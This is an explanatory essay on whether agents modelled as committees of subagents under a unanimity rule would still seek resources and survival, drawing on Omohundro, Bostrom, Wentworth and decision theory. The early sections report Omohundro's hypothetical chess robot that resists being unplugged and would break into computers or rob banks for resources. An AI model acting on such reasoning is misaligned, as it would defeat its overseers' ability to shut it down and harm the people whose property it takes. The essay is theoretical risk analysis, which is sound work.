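# Agents as committees of drives: when every member would agree to gain resources

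## The question: do agents without a single goal still want resources?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions by ranking their outcomes. People are agents, and for most purposes so are firms and chess-playing robots. The usual model gives an agent one goal, or weighs all its aims on one scale. Another model treats the agent as a committee. Its members are drives or subagents, each with its own preferences, and they decide jointly by some rule. Under the strictest such rule, the committee changes course only when no member objects.

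The choice of model matters for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals (things they want for their own sake) would find the same means useful. The usual examples are the agent's own survival and resources. A resource is anything that expands what its holder can bring about, such as money, energy or computing power. Writers on the risks of advanced AI rely on the thesis because, if true, it would let them predict some of a machine's behavior without knowing its goals. Their arguments have mostly been about agents with a single goal. A committee has no single goal and may be unable to rank some options, so we need a separate argument to determine whether it would also gather resources and keep itself running.

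### The argument for instrumental convergence

In an early paper on this question, *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007; published in conference proceedings in 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies, unless something explicitly counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so plans that end with it being unplugged score very low, which gives it a reason to prevent that. It also needs computers to search for good moves, and money would buy chess books and tutors. Plans that bring in computing power or money therefore score better than similar plans that don't, even if they involve breaking into computers or robbing banks,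 because the goal attaches no penalty to either. The goal doesn't include survival or money, but both help the robot win at chess, and they would help in much the same way if it had a different goal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the thesis and stated it more carefully. Some things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one example. If an agent's goal extends into the future and the agent could advance it by acting later, it has a reason now to survive, even if it doesn't value its own existence.

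Bostrom's argument that agents would seek resources rests on how versatile resources are. With mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose, and an agent can put whatever it cannot use directly into backups and defences. Even an agent with a modest goal might want more. One that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then spend further resources repeatedly checking the count, as long as this didn't sacrifice anything else it cared about. Bostrom notes that an agent may not benefit from expanding if it lacks easy ways to acquire or convert resources, or if it arrives after rivals have taken what was available.

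Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", which suggests a psychological tug; people file tax returns for good instrumental reasons without having a drive to do so. The word is ambiguous too, because the drives in the committee model are the members, whose goals the agent serves, while Omohundro's drives are means to a goal. The question is whether a committee of members, such as one that loves chess, would agree to seek resources such as computing power.

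### One goal at a time

Bostrom's "wide range of final goals" is a range across possible agents, each with one goal. One agent makes paperclips, another calculates the digits of pi, and another counts grains of sand. For each, the test is whether more resources would increase "the chances of the agent's goal being realized". Omohundro's robot also has a single goal, playing chess. It would resist being altered to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

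Omohundro (2009) considered agents with conflicting aims in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture. He supposed that designers wanted a robot to play both chess and checkers, and asked how it should weigh the two. His answer was a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. Suppose a chess win counts 3 and a checkers win counts 2. If the robot could use an hour to win either four games of chess or five of checkers, chess would score 12 and checkers 10, so it would play chess. The weights combine the two aims into one by fixing how many checkers wins make up for one fewer chess win. The original argument then applies, with total score in place of games of chess.

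To argue that an agent should have such weights, Omohundro appealed to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theorem and to the threat of exploitation. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. This is a good reason to avoid circular preferences, but a poor reason to think that an agent must rank every pair of outcomes, since it can leave some pairs unranked and still never go in circles. The theorem does not show that an agent must rank every pair either, because it assumes that the agent can do so and derives the utility function from that ranking.

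### Complete and incomplete preferences

This assumption is called completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines an agent's preferences as complete when, for any two options A and B, the agent finds A at least as good as B or B at least as good as A. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, and if only one holds, it strictly prefers the better option. Preferences are incomplete when neither holds for at least one pair.

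Some incompleteness in preferences is harmless and temporary. Someone choosing among five objects who already knows which is best doesn't need to rank the other four, and could perhaps do so on reflection. Other incompleteness remains after any amount of reflection. One of the encyclopedia's examples is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

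Indifference between two options can look the same from outside as not ranking them, because in both cases the agent prefers neither. A small improvement to one option distinguishes the two. If someone doesn't care which of two envelopes they get, each holding $20, they will want the first once a dollar is added to it. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) uses the example of choosing between becoming a lawyer, which pays better, and becoming a poet, which is more fulfilling. Someone with no precise way of trading pay against fulfilment may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither if the lawyer's salary rises by a dollar. A lack of preference that survives a small improvement is called a preferential gap.

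The test adds a dollar to option A to make A+, which we assume the agent strictly prefers to A. If the agent were indifferent between A and B, it would consider them equally good, so it would have to prefer A+ to B as well. Since it does not prefer A+ to B, it is not indifferent between A and B.

Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, find a hint of the test in Leonard Savage's work from 1954 and a version of it in work from 1958 by R. Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later made the test familiar with a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Andersson and Hsieh also report two objections to it. Some philosophers hold that the two careers can be ranked, but the chooser doesn't know the ranking. Others attribute the difficulty to vagueness. On their view, either one career is better or the two are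 equally good, but it is indeterminate which. Francis and Gustafsson think it is far from clear that rationality permits incomplete preferences.

These doubts apply less to a committee. Each member can have a complete, precise ranking and know it fully. But if members rank a pair of options differently and no rule weighs one member's loss against another's gain, the committee has no ranking of that pair to discover, so the gap isn't just ignorance. Whether such a committee is rational is a separate dispute.

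### Flatmates and the unanimity rule

Three flatmates, Ana, Ben and Chloe, share a household fund and spend from it only if nobody objects. Someone proposes buying a dishwasher. Ana and Ben hate washing up, so they would gain. Chloe eats out every night and has no other use for the money, so the purchase makes no difference to her. Buying the dishwasher would be a Pareto improvement, the economists' term (after Vilfredo Pareto) for a change that makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. Under the unanimity rule, a group makes a change only if it is a Pareto improvement.

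Now suppose the dishwasher would have to stand where Chloe keeps her bicycle. Ana and Ben still gain a great deal, and Chloe loses a little. The flatmates would buy it if they decided by majority vote, or if a referee added up everyone's satisfaction. Under the unanimity rule, Chloe's objection blocks the purchase however small her loss, because the rule never weighs one person's gain against another's loss. The flatmates then get the default, the outcome when they agree on nothing, so the money stays in the fund and the bicycle stays where it is.

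Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, applied the same idea to the inside of a single agent. Each member approves a change only if its own utility does not fall, and the agent acts only on changes that every member approves. When the members disagree, the agent keeps what it has. Wentworth distinguished this from indifference, since an indifferent agent would let someone swap its holdings back and forth as long as the swaps were free. The number of members the model needs depends on the order dimension of the agent's preferences.

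### The simple argument from unanimous benefit

Bostrom's thesis and the unanimity rule together suggest an argument that agents without a single goal still want resources. Each member can probably use more resources to get what it wants, and each needs the agent to exist because it acts through the agent. Gaining resources therefore makes every member better off, and so does keeping the agent running. Both are Pareto improvements, so the committee should approve them unanimously.

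A committee can prefer having more resources without assigning weights to its members' aims. Suppose Omohundro's two aims are two members, one that cares only about chess wins and one that cares only about checkers wins. The robot has ten hours of computing a day, which the members split evenly, and each hour produces one win, so it gets five chess wins and five checkers wins a day. If someone offers four more hours for free and the members split them evenly, it gets seven of each. A robot with a utility function would accept the offer whatever positive weights it gave the two games, since seven of each beats five of each on any weighting. The committee can also rank seven of each above five of each, because both members get more wins, even though it has no way to decide how many checkers wins a chess win is worth.

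The argument places within a single agent the range of goals that Bostrom spread across many possible agents. This makes agreement harder to secure, because instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, while the unanimity rule requires every member to go along. Suppose nine in ten possible goals would give their holder no reason to object to a particular gain, and suppose the members' goals are independent of one another. A committee of five would then approve the gain about 59 percent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), and a committee of ten about 35 percent. Committees whose members had related goals would approve it more often. A member unaffected by the gain would not block it, because only a loss gives a member grounds to object.

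Even if every member would welcome free resources, the argument can fail because of what the members must give up to gain them, how the gain is divided among them, or what happens by default if they don't agree.

Gaining resources usually means giving something up. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft that disputes much of Bostrom's thesis, J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help with most people's projects, but most people sensibly don't try to become one because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. A single-goal agent can simply subtract the loss from the gain, but in a committee it also matters which member bears the loss. Suppose the robot can pay for extra computing only by selling its chess library, after which it wins four games of chess and seven of checkers. With the weights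 of 3 and 2 used above, the total score rises from 25 to 26, so a robot with that utility function sells the library. The committee keeps it, because selling would lose the chess member a win.

A member benefits from resources only when the committee uses them for something that member cares about. For agents with a utility function, Omohundro proposed moving resources towards whichever part of the system adds most to expected utility (the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) until the last unit adds the same everywhere. This requires a common scale, which a committee lacks. A committee instead needs a division rule, which settles how it uses what it has and so what each member gets. If all four free hours go to checkers, the robot wins five games of chess and nine of checkers, and the chess member has no grounds for a veto. But if the busier checkers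 schedule also ties up the robot's only arm, so that chess falls to four wins while checkers rises to ten, the chess member will refuse the offer, even though the committee had to give up nothing to get the hours.

Under the unanimity rule, a member is worse off if a deal leaves it with less than the default, which is what happens if the members fail to agree. The sale of the chess library failed because the chess member could count on five wins without the sale. If the robot's computers were wearing out, so that doing nothing would leave three wins in each game, the same sale would give both members more than the default, and the committee would approve it.

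Survival depends on the default even more directly. Suppose the flatmates' lease renews every year unless all three sign to end it. Ben, who would rather the household broke up, cannot end it alone. If the lease instead lapses unless all three sign to renew it, Ben can end the household by declining to sign, though nobody's preferences have changed. Similarly, a committee member that would do better if the agent no longer existed can stop the agent by withholding consent only when stopping is the default.

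## How a unanimity rule produces incomplete preferences

Wentworth's main example in *Why Subagents?* is a committee that owns a pizza. The pizza can be plain or have pepperoni, mushrooms or both. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares about the other's topping. Suppose each member's utility is 1 if the pizza has the topping that member wants and 0 if it doesn't.

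| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Suppose someone offers to swap the committee's pizza for a different one. These utilities determine whether the committee accepts each of the twelve possible swaps. In the next table, P marks a veto by the pepperoni member and M a veto by the mushroom member.

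| Has now | Offered plain | Offered pepperoni | Offered mushroom | Offered both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | passes | passes | passes |
| Pepperoni | P | – | P | passes |
| Mushroom | M | M | – | passes |
| Both | P and M | M | P | – |

The committee accepts the five swaps that add toppings without removing any. It refuses the same swaps in reverse, as would any agent that liked toppings. The only other swaps are pepperoni for mushroom and mushroom for pepperoni. The committee refuses both, so it prefers neither pizza to the other, although each member has a complete ranking of all four.

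This is a preferential gap. The committee would trade an ordinary pepperoni pizza for a more generous one that gives the pepperoni member 1.1 instead of 1. It still would not trade a mushroom pizza for the generous pepperoni one, because the mushroom member would drop from 1 to 0.

The committee never returns to a pizza it has given up, because every swap it approves raises one member's utility and lowers nobody's, so the sum of the two utilities goes up each time. But the pizza it ends up with can depend on the order of the offers. If it starts with plain and someone offers mushroom first, it takes mushroom and then refuses pepperoni. If someone offers pepperoni first, it takes pepperoni and keeps it.

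Wentworth considers describing such an agent with a "weak" utility function, which gives the better option a higher number wherever the agent has a preference. Plain could get 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both 3. These numbers wrongly predict that the agent will trade pepperoni for mushroom, and swapping the 1 and the 2 wrongly predicts the reverse trade. If pepperoni and mushroom both get 1, and the agent moves only to a higher number, all twelve predictions are correct. But then the generous pepperoni pizza must get more than 1, which wrongly predicts that the agent will give up mushroom for it. Representing the missing preference takes two numbers for each pizza instead of one.

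### From preferences back to a committee

The argument also works in reverse. Suppose we know an agent's preferences, including which pairs of options it has no preference between, but nothing about its internal structure. Wentworth argues that if the preferences contain no cycles and there are finitely many options, some committee that requires unanimous agreement has exactly those preferences.

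We can build the committee by filling in the gaps in the preferences. The pizza preferences have one gap, between pepperoni and mushroom. We can fill it in two ways, so we create one member for each. One member ranks the pizzas, from worst to best, as plain, pepperoni, mushroom, both, and the other swaps pepperoni and mushroom. They agree about everything else, so the committee has the preferences we started with.

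For a larger set of options, we can list every complete ranking that respects the agent's existing preferences and create a member for each. If the agent prefers A to B, so does every member. If it ranks neither above the other, at least one member ranks A above B and at least one ranks B above A, so some member vetoes a swap in either direction. The mathematicians Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller proved the theorem behind this construction in 1941. As stated in *A characterization of two-agent Pareto representable orderings* (Candeal, 2023), the theorem is that any partial order (a ranking that may have gaps but has no cycles) is the intersection of all the total orders (rankings without gaps) that extend it. The intersection keeps only the comparisons on which all the total orders agree.

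A much smaller committee is usually enough. The order dimension of a set of preferences is the smallest number of complete rankings whose agreement reproduces those preferences. This is also the smallest number of members the committee needs. Preferences without gaps have order dimension 1, so an agent with a single utility function is a committee of one. The pizza preferences have order dimension 2. Candeal proved that two members are always enough for up to five options, but not always for six.

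With olives added to the menu, two members can be too few. Consider the three pizzas with one topping and the three with two. Suppose the agent prefers adding a second topping to any one-topping pizza, but has no other preferences among the six. Since it has no preference between pepperoni and mushroom-and-olive, some member must rank pepperoni higher. Otherwise, no member would object to switching from pepperoni to mushroom-and-olive. For the same reason, some member must rank mushroom above pepperoni-and-olive.

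One member can't rank pepperoni above mushroom-and-olive and also rank mushroom above pepperoni-and-olive. It must find mushroom-and-olive at least as good as mushroom alone, and pepperoni-and-olive at least as good as pepperoni alone. It would therefore rank pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above pepperoni, which is impossible. The same reasoning applies to olives, so each topping needs its own member.

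*Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings* (Candeal, 2024) gives utilities for three members in a six-option example with this structure. In pizza terms, the first member ranks every pizza with pepperoni above every pizza without it, the second does the same for olives, and the third for mushrooms.

The argument extends to any number of toppings, so there is no limit to how many members a committee might need. Candeal also gives an example that no finite committee can represent, which amounts to a menu with infinitely many toppings where every pizza has either exactly one topping or all but one. An infinite committee with one member for each topping does represent it.

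Counting the full list of completed rankings would overstate how many members might veto a gain in resources. A committee of all these rankings has the same preferences as the smallest committee, so its extra members never block a swap that the smallest committee would accept.

### Choosing among gambles

The pizza examples so far have had certain outcomes, but most actions have uncertain results. Wentworth conjectured that a committee of expected-utility maximizers could represent agents in that setting too, and called the question "a wide-open problem". Economists had already proved a theorem for the important case where the agent knows the probabilities.

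Von Neumann and Morgenstern anticipated the idea in 1944. They conceded that a person may not always be able to decide which of two alternatives to prefer. A theory was still possible without assuming that people always can, they wrote, but it would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", which they did not develop. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok developed it in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004). One reason they gave, in a 2002 draft, was that a decision-maker may consist of several agents with different objectives, as a coalition does.

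Their theorem is about lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible prize. The agent's preferences may be incomplete, but they must be transitive, which means that if p is at least as good as q and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r. They must also satisfy two axioms.

- **Independence.** If p is at least as good as q, this remains so when we mix each of them with the same third lottery in the same proportions.
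- **Continuity.** Suppose one sequence of lotteries approaches p and another approaches q. If each lottery in the first sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then p is at least as good as q.

The set of prizes must also meet a technical condition, which every finite set meets. Preferences satisfy the two axioms if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

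p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under lottery p. Each function in U can serve as a committee member. If the preferences are complete, one function is enough, and the result is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

Suppose the pizza committee has pepperoni, and someone offers a gamble with a 90 percent chance of both toppings and a 10 percent chance of plain. The mushroom member's expected utility would rise from 0 to 0.9, but the pepperoni member's would fall from 1 to 0.9, so the pepperoni member would veto the gamble. It would do the same for any chance of plain, however small. If the other outcome were pepperoni instead of plain, the pepperoni member would lose nothing and the committee would accept the gamble.

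In 1962, Robert Aumann had instead looked for a single utility function that agrees with an incomplete preference wherever the agent has a preference. Dubra and colleagues showed that such a function exists under their axioms, but pointed out that nobody can recover the original preferences from it. For example, the sum of the two pizza members' utilities gives pepperoni a score of 1 and the gamble that could end in plain 1.8, so an agent that maximized the sum would take a gamble that the committee refuses.

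### Why the committee keeps what it has

When an agent prefers neither of two options, its preferences don't determine which one it will choose. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, adds a separate assumption, called inertia, that the agent leaves the status quo only for an alternative it prefers.

Without inertia, an agent with a gap in its preferences might trade the generous pepperoni pizza for mushroom, and then mushroom for ordinary pepperoni. Neither trade goes against its preferences, but it ends up with a pizza it likes less than the one it started with. *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000), a discussion paper from Australia's central bank, describes inertia as Bewley's way of preventing such inconsistent series of decisions. A committee under the unanimity rule would refuse the first trade because the pepperoni member would be worse off,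 so the rule gives the committee inertia as long as its default is to keep what it has.

Bewley's theory, though, is about a single agent rather than a committee. It builds on the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. The agent has one utility function but considers a range of probabilities, and it gives up the status quo only for an option that does better under every probability in the range.

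Suppose an investor thinks the chance that interest rates will rise is somewhere between 40 and 60 percent. One bet pays 12 if they rise and loses 10 if they don't. Its expected value is −1.2 at one end of the range and 3.2 at the other, so the investor declines it. The opposite bet, which pays 12 if rates don't rise and loses 10 if they do, has the same two values at opposite ends, so the investor declines that as well. (For simplicity, utility here is just the amount won or lost.)

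But half of each bet combined pays 1 whatever happens, so the investor accepts. A diagram in the Australian paper shows that an agent can refuse each of two gambles but prefer a combination of them to the status quo. Likewise, suppose one proposal gives a committee's first member 12 and takes 10 from the second, and another does the reverse. Each fails alone, but both members gain 2 if the committee adopts the proposals together.

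The paper also notes that inertia does not determine which alternative to choose when several beat the status quo. Starting from plain, the pizza committee would accept either pepperoni or mushroom, but the unanimity rule does not settle which to take if it can have only one.

Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, approached the problem from the agent's observable choices. Status quo bias is a tendency to favor an option because one already has it. In a 1989 experiment by Jack Knetsch, about half the participants who owned neither of two goods chose the first, but around 90 percent of those who already owned it kept it. One of Masatlioglu and Ok's axioms requires that someone who gives up x for y would choose only to keep y if they had owned it to begin with.

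*A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013), by the same authors, gives a simpler set of axioms for finitely many options. An agent satisfies them if and only if its choices follow this procedure. The agent scores the options on several criteria. If it has a status quo, it discards every option that scores lower than the status quo on any criterion, then chooses the remaining option with the highest total score. If it has no status quo, it chooses the option with the highest total score from the full set.

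Suppose someone's current job scores 5 for pay and 5 for interest. One offer scores 6 on both, and another scores 12 for pay and 4 for interest. The worker rules out the second offer because it is less interesting than the current job, and takes the first. Someone with no job would choose the second because its scores add up to 16, while the first offer's add up to 12.

This model makes the idea of a gap harder to apply. A worker who held either of the two new jobs would refuse to swap it for the other, just as the pizza committee refuses to swap pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse. But the worker can weigh pay against interest, and does so when there is no status quo to protect. So refusing swaps in both directions doesn't show that an agent lacks a common scale for its aims. A better test is to offer both options to an agent that has neither, and see whether slightly improving the one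 it rejects would change its choice.

### Wealth as a hidden state

An agent's preferences can also appear to change when nothing visible has changed. Wentworth gives the example of a financial market, which can be efficient, meaning nobody can exploit it for free money, and still have no utility function of its own. This is because what the market buys depends on how wealth is distributed among its traders.

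Suppose a market has two traders who buy at prices set elsewhere. The bold trader keeps 80 percent of their wealth in shares and the cautious trader keeps 20 percent. If each has $50, the market as a whole holds $50 in shares. If past trades have left the bold trader with $90 and the cautious one with $10, the market holds $74 in shares. Total wealth and prices are the same in both cases, and neither trader's tastes have changed. Someone who saw only prices and the total portfolio might conclude that the market's preference for shares had grown.

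Wentworth calls such an internal variable a hidden state. The market has no preference between an even split of wealth and the 90–10 split, because moving either way would make one trader poorer, and that trader would refuse. Once each option's description includes the distribution of wealth, the apparent change of preference becomes an ordinary gap in the market's preferences, which a committee can represent.

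In the market, unanimity applies to the final result of a trade, after any payments among the traders. If a deal with an outsider would earn the bold trader $5 and cost the cautious trader $2, the bold trader can pay the cautious one $3, so that the bold trader gains $2 and the cautious one gains $1. Under Wentworth's rule, the traders accept an outside trade if they can share its effects so that none of them ends up worse off. The pizza committee, as described, has no way to make such payments, so it would have to refuse a comparable offer.

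Wentworth extends the method to any agent whose preferences depend on its past. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. We can treat "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states, and keep splitting states this way until the preferences no longer depend on history.

Without some limit, this method can explain too much. Omohundro's driver wastes fuel circling through Memphis, Chicago and New York. But if we count each visit to Memphis as a different state, the driver never returns to the same state, and a committee could represent even this behavior. To learn anything from the representation, we need independent evidence that the hidden state exists, such as account balances in a market.

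### Whether the members exist

The representation theorems prove only that a committee could have the same preferences as an agent. The agent may not contain a committee, and often several different committees would fit its preferences.

Two committees fit the pizza preferences. In the original, each member cares about one topping. In the one built by filling the gap, both members like both toppings, but one prefers mushroom to pepperoni and the other prefers pepperoni to mushroom. The two committees make the same choices among the four pizzas, but they can differ over gambles. Suppose each member of the second committee gives the pizzas utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, from worst to best. The gamble with a 90 percent chance of both toppings and a 10 percent chance of plain is worth 2.7 to each member, while pepperoni is worth 1 to one and 2 to the other. This committee therefore gives up pepperoni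 for the gamble, which the original committee refused.

Knowing an agent's preferences over gambles therefore narrows down the possible committees, and Dubra and colleagues established how far. We can multiply a member's utility by a positive number or add a constant to it without changing the committee's preferences. We can also add members whose utilities are weighted sums of the existing ones, with no negative weights. For example, the original pizza committee could gain a third member that likes both toppings equally, with a utility of 0 for plain, 1 for either topping and 2 for both. This member would never object to a change that the other two accept, so nobody could detect it from the committee's choices. Any finite committee with these preferences over gambles must still include the original two members, apart from changes of scale. But this only tells us which utility functions describe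 the preferences, not whether separate parts of the agent have those utilities.

Incomplete preferences can arise without any conflict among parts. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) mentions disagreement among several decision-makers as one reason to drop completeness, but it also mentions a single decision-maker's limited ability to tell options apart and an observer's partial information about what the decision-maker prefers. Bewley's investor has incomplete preferences because of ignorance about the world, and limited computation can have a similar effect. A chess program that runs out of time to compare two moves might play whichever it considered first, even though it has only one goal and a longer search would have found a difference.

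More information or time to think can help distinguish these cases. If Bewley's investor learns that the chance of a rise in interest rates is exactly 55 percent, the first bet has an expected value of 2.1 and the second −0.1, so the investor takes the first, declines the second, and no longer has a gap in preferences. The pizza members already know what is on each pizza and disagree about which toppings they want, so more facts about the pizzas would not help them agree. The test is imperfect, because some people remain uncertain however much they learn, and information can change what a member thinks it will get from a deal.

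*Why Subagents?* treats the claim that humans contain many negotiating subagents as a hypothesis. Wentworth suggests someday testing it by looking for separate optimizers in a complete map of a person's brain connections. Such a test would need evidence about the person's internal workings as well as their choices.

Some predictions are the same whether an agent's utility functions belong to real members or are only a convenient description. For instance, we can predict whether the agent will accept an offer of extra computing power with a known result if we know which outcomes it prefers and that it keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. We need to know more to predict bargains, because a chess-loving member can give up a veto today in return for computing time tomorrow only if something in the agent can make that exchange and hold the other members to it. Bewley's investor,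 for example, has a range of probabilities but no separate parties to strike a deal.

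## When a resource gain leaves no member worse off

### What makes something a resource

A resource is useful for many purposes, and using it for one leaves less for the others. Computing power, for example, would help both a chess player and a weather forecaster, but they can't both use the same hour of it. An agent usually benefits from having more of a resource under its own control, but not always from there being more of it in the world. Troops are a resource for the general who commands them but a threat to the opposing general.

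*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) formalizes how a gain can expand what an agent is able to bring about. Each plan open to an agent leads to a lottery over final outcomes, so the agent's situation can be described by the set of lotteries it could choose. In Tarsney's most demanding sense, an agent gains power when its new set contains the old one and extends beyond it in every direction. More money, energy or computing power could have this effect, although Tarsney acknowledges that treating them as helpful for any end is an idealization.

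An agent that maximizes expected utility wants such a gain unless it values all outcomes equally. The new set contains the best lottery from the old set and every lottery close to it, so the agent can do better by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

This reasoning applies to each member of a committee separately, but the committee has to choose one lottery for all of them. Suppose one member wants as much rain as possible and another wants as little as possible, and their utilities are exact opposites. Either would welcome sole control over the weather, but they can't agree on any use of shared control, because whatever helps one hurts the other.

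Members can also disagree about which kind of power is worth having. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of situations by power can reliably predict the choices of agents whose goals we don't know. The proof compares two kinds of power. With ten outcomes, the first lets the agent rule out one and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, with a probability of 1/4 rather than 1/12.

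Suppose a committee has two members. One fears a single outcome and is equally happy with the rest, so it does better by ruling that outcome out. The other hopes for a different outcome and finds the rest worthless, so it does better by making that outcome more likely. If each member assigns a utility of 1 to good outcomes and 0 to bad ones, their expected utilities are as follows.

| What the committee can do | Fearful member | Hopeful member |
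|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all ten outcomes equally likely) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Rule out the feared outcome | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| Triple the odds of the hoped-for outcome | 0.92 | 0.25 |

If the committee has no power, it would accept either kind. Once it has one kind, it won't swap that for the other, just as the pizza committee won't swap pepperoni for mushroom.

### The measuring-stick problem

Some writers instead argue from coherence arguments that agents want resources. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post that disputes these arguments, sets out their usual steps. An agent that doesn't act as if it maximized expected utility is liable to choose a strategy when another available strategy would be better whatever happens. Sufficiently advanced agents won't do that, so they will act like expected-utility maximizers. Writers then typically add that such agents are likely to want power and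 resources.

The arguments already rely on the agent wanting a resource. Omohundro's driver, who circles through Memphis, Chicago and New York, is worse off only if they would rather have kept the fuel or the money that paid for it.

Wentworth calls money a "measuring stick of utility" in such arguments. Money works as one because more of it is better, all else equal, and because amounts of it add up, so we can total the cost of a series of trades. The thousandth dollar can be worth less than the first, as long as it is worth something.

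Wentworth concedes that coherence arguments assume agents want resources, and defends the assumption by appealing to instrumental convergence. Money and energy help with so many goals that a system which throws them away probably won't change the world much, so we have less reason to care about it. Wentworth calls this argument intuitive rather than mathematical. It is a reasonable basis for inferring an agent's preferences from the resources it will give up. But if we use instrumental convergence to justify the assumption, we can't use the coherence arguments as evidence for instrumental convergence.

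There is also a practical difficulty, which Wentworth calls the measuring stick problem. In a world with unfamiliar physics, we would need a way to recognize which things work like money before we knew what the agents there wanted, or even which parts of that world were agents.

We can't assume that even ordinary money is a reliable measure of a committee's preferences. If one member dislikes what the others would buy, it may prefer the shared fund to be smaller. The committee then has no preference between a larger fund and a smaller one, even if nothing else differs. To find out whether a committee wants a resource, we have to work out what the resource would do for each member.

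### A test for small changes

Suppose we describe a committee's situation by a list of quantities, such as how much computing power it has. A proposed change is then a list d of how much each quantity would rise or fall. For each member i, let g_i list how much the member values one more unit of each quantity, with negative numbers for things it would rather have less of. To score the proposal for that member, we multiply each change by the value the member places on it and add up the results. The usual notation for this sum is g_i · d. No member objects if

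g_i · d ≥ 0 for every member i.

The unanimity rule also requires at least one of the scores to be above zero, so that somebody gains.

Strictly, this test applies only to small changes, because the value of one more unit can depend on how many units the committee already has. g_i · d closely approximates the change in the member's utility when the change in resources is small, but for a large change it is exact only if the values per unit stay the same throughout.

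The same condition appears in machine learning, where engineers often train one model to do well on several objectives at once. For each objective, they calculate a gradient, which lists how quickly the objective changes as they adjust each of the model's internal numbers. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, call a direction "non-conflicting" if it meets the condition for every gradient. The set of all such directions is the dual cone of the gradients. (Their objectives are errors to reduce, so the training step goes in the direction of −d.)

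Because the proposals that pass form a cone, doubling a passing proposal gives another that passes, and so does adding any two passing proposals. As long as the values per unit stay fixed, the test therefore depends on a proposal's proportions, not its overall size.

Each new member can only shrink the set of changes that everyone accepts. A new member removes few changes if its values point in almost the same direction as an existing member's, but can remove many if its values are very different. Suppose there are three quantities and each member's values point in a random direction, independently of the others. Each member then has a one in two chance of accepting a random proposal, so the chance that all members accept it is one in eight with three members and about one in a thousand with ten. With up to three members, there is always some change that would benefit everyone. The chance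 that such a change exists falls to 50 percent with six members and 9 percent with ten.

But the thesis of instrumental convergence is that values are not random in this way. If every member gains from more computing power, a proposal that only adds computing power passes no matter how many members there are.

Hu and colleagues also describe Pareto stationary points, where no change would benefit every member. At these points, some weighted average of the members' gradients is zero. If a change gave every member a positive score, the same weighted average of their scores would be positive, but it has to be zero. When every member places a positive value on computing power, that value is also positive in every weighted average of the gradients, so no average can be zero and the point can't be Pareto stationary.

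When every member would agree to gain resources, their interests still leave room for a common gain, though the committee may not be able to get what they want. As it collects more computing power, some members may run out of uses for it, or the heat and noise may start to bother them, and the agreement can then end.

### Computing power, forest and delay

Imagine a three-member committee that runs a research station beside a forest. People in a nearby village depend on the forest for food and timber. The station can add racks of computers, clear or replant hectares of forest, and delay or speed up its work by some number of weeks. Each member places a fixed value on each additional rack, hectare, and week.

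| Member | One more rack | One more hectare of forest | One more week of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which wants large simulations | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| B, which wants to preserve the forest | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C, which wants timely storm warnings | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The first of three proposals adds two racks and delays the work by half a week, which we write as (2, 0, 0.5). The second adds two racks and clears two hectares of forest. The third adds six racks and clears the same two hectares.

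| Proposal | A's score | B's score | C's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0.5) | 5.5 | 2 | 1 | passes |
| (2, −2, 0) | 6 | −2 | 2 | B vetoes |
| (6, −2, 0) | 18 | 2 | 6 | passes |

In the first proposal, A and C both dislike the delay, but each gains more from the racks than it loses. In the second, B gains 2 from the racks and loses 4 from the clearing. In the third, B gains 6 and still loses 4, so it agrees. B would not agree if the second proposal were simply enlarged to six racks and six hectares cleared, because its score would drop to −6.

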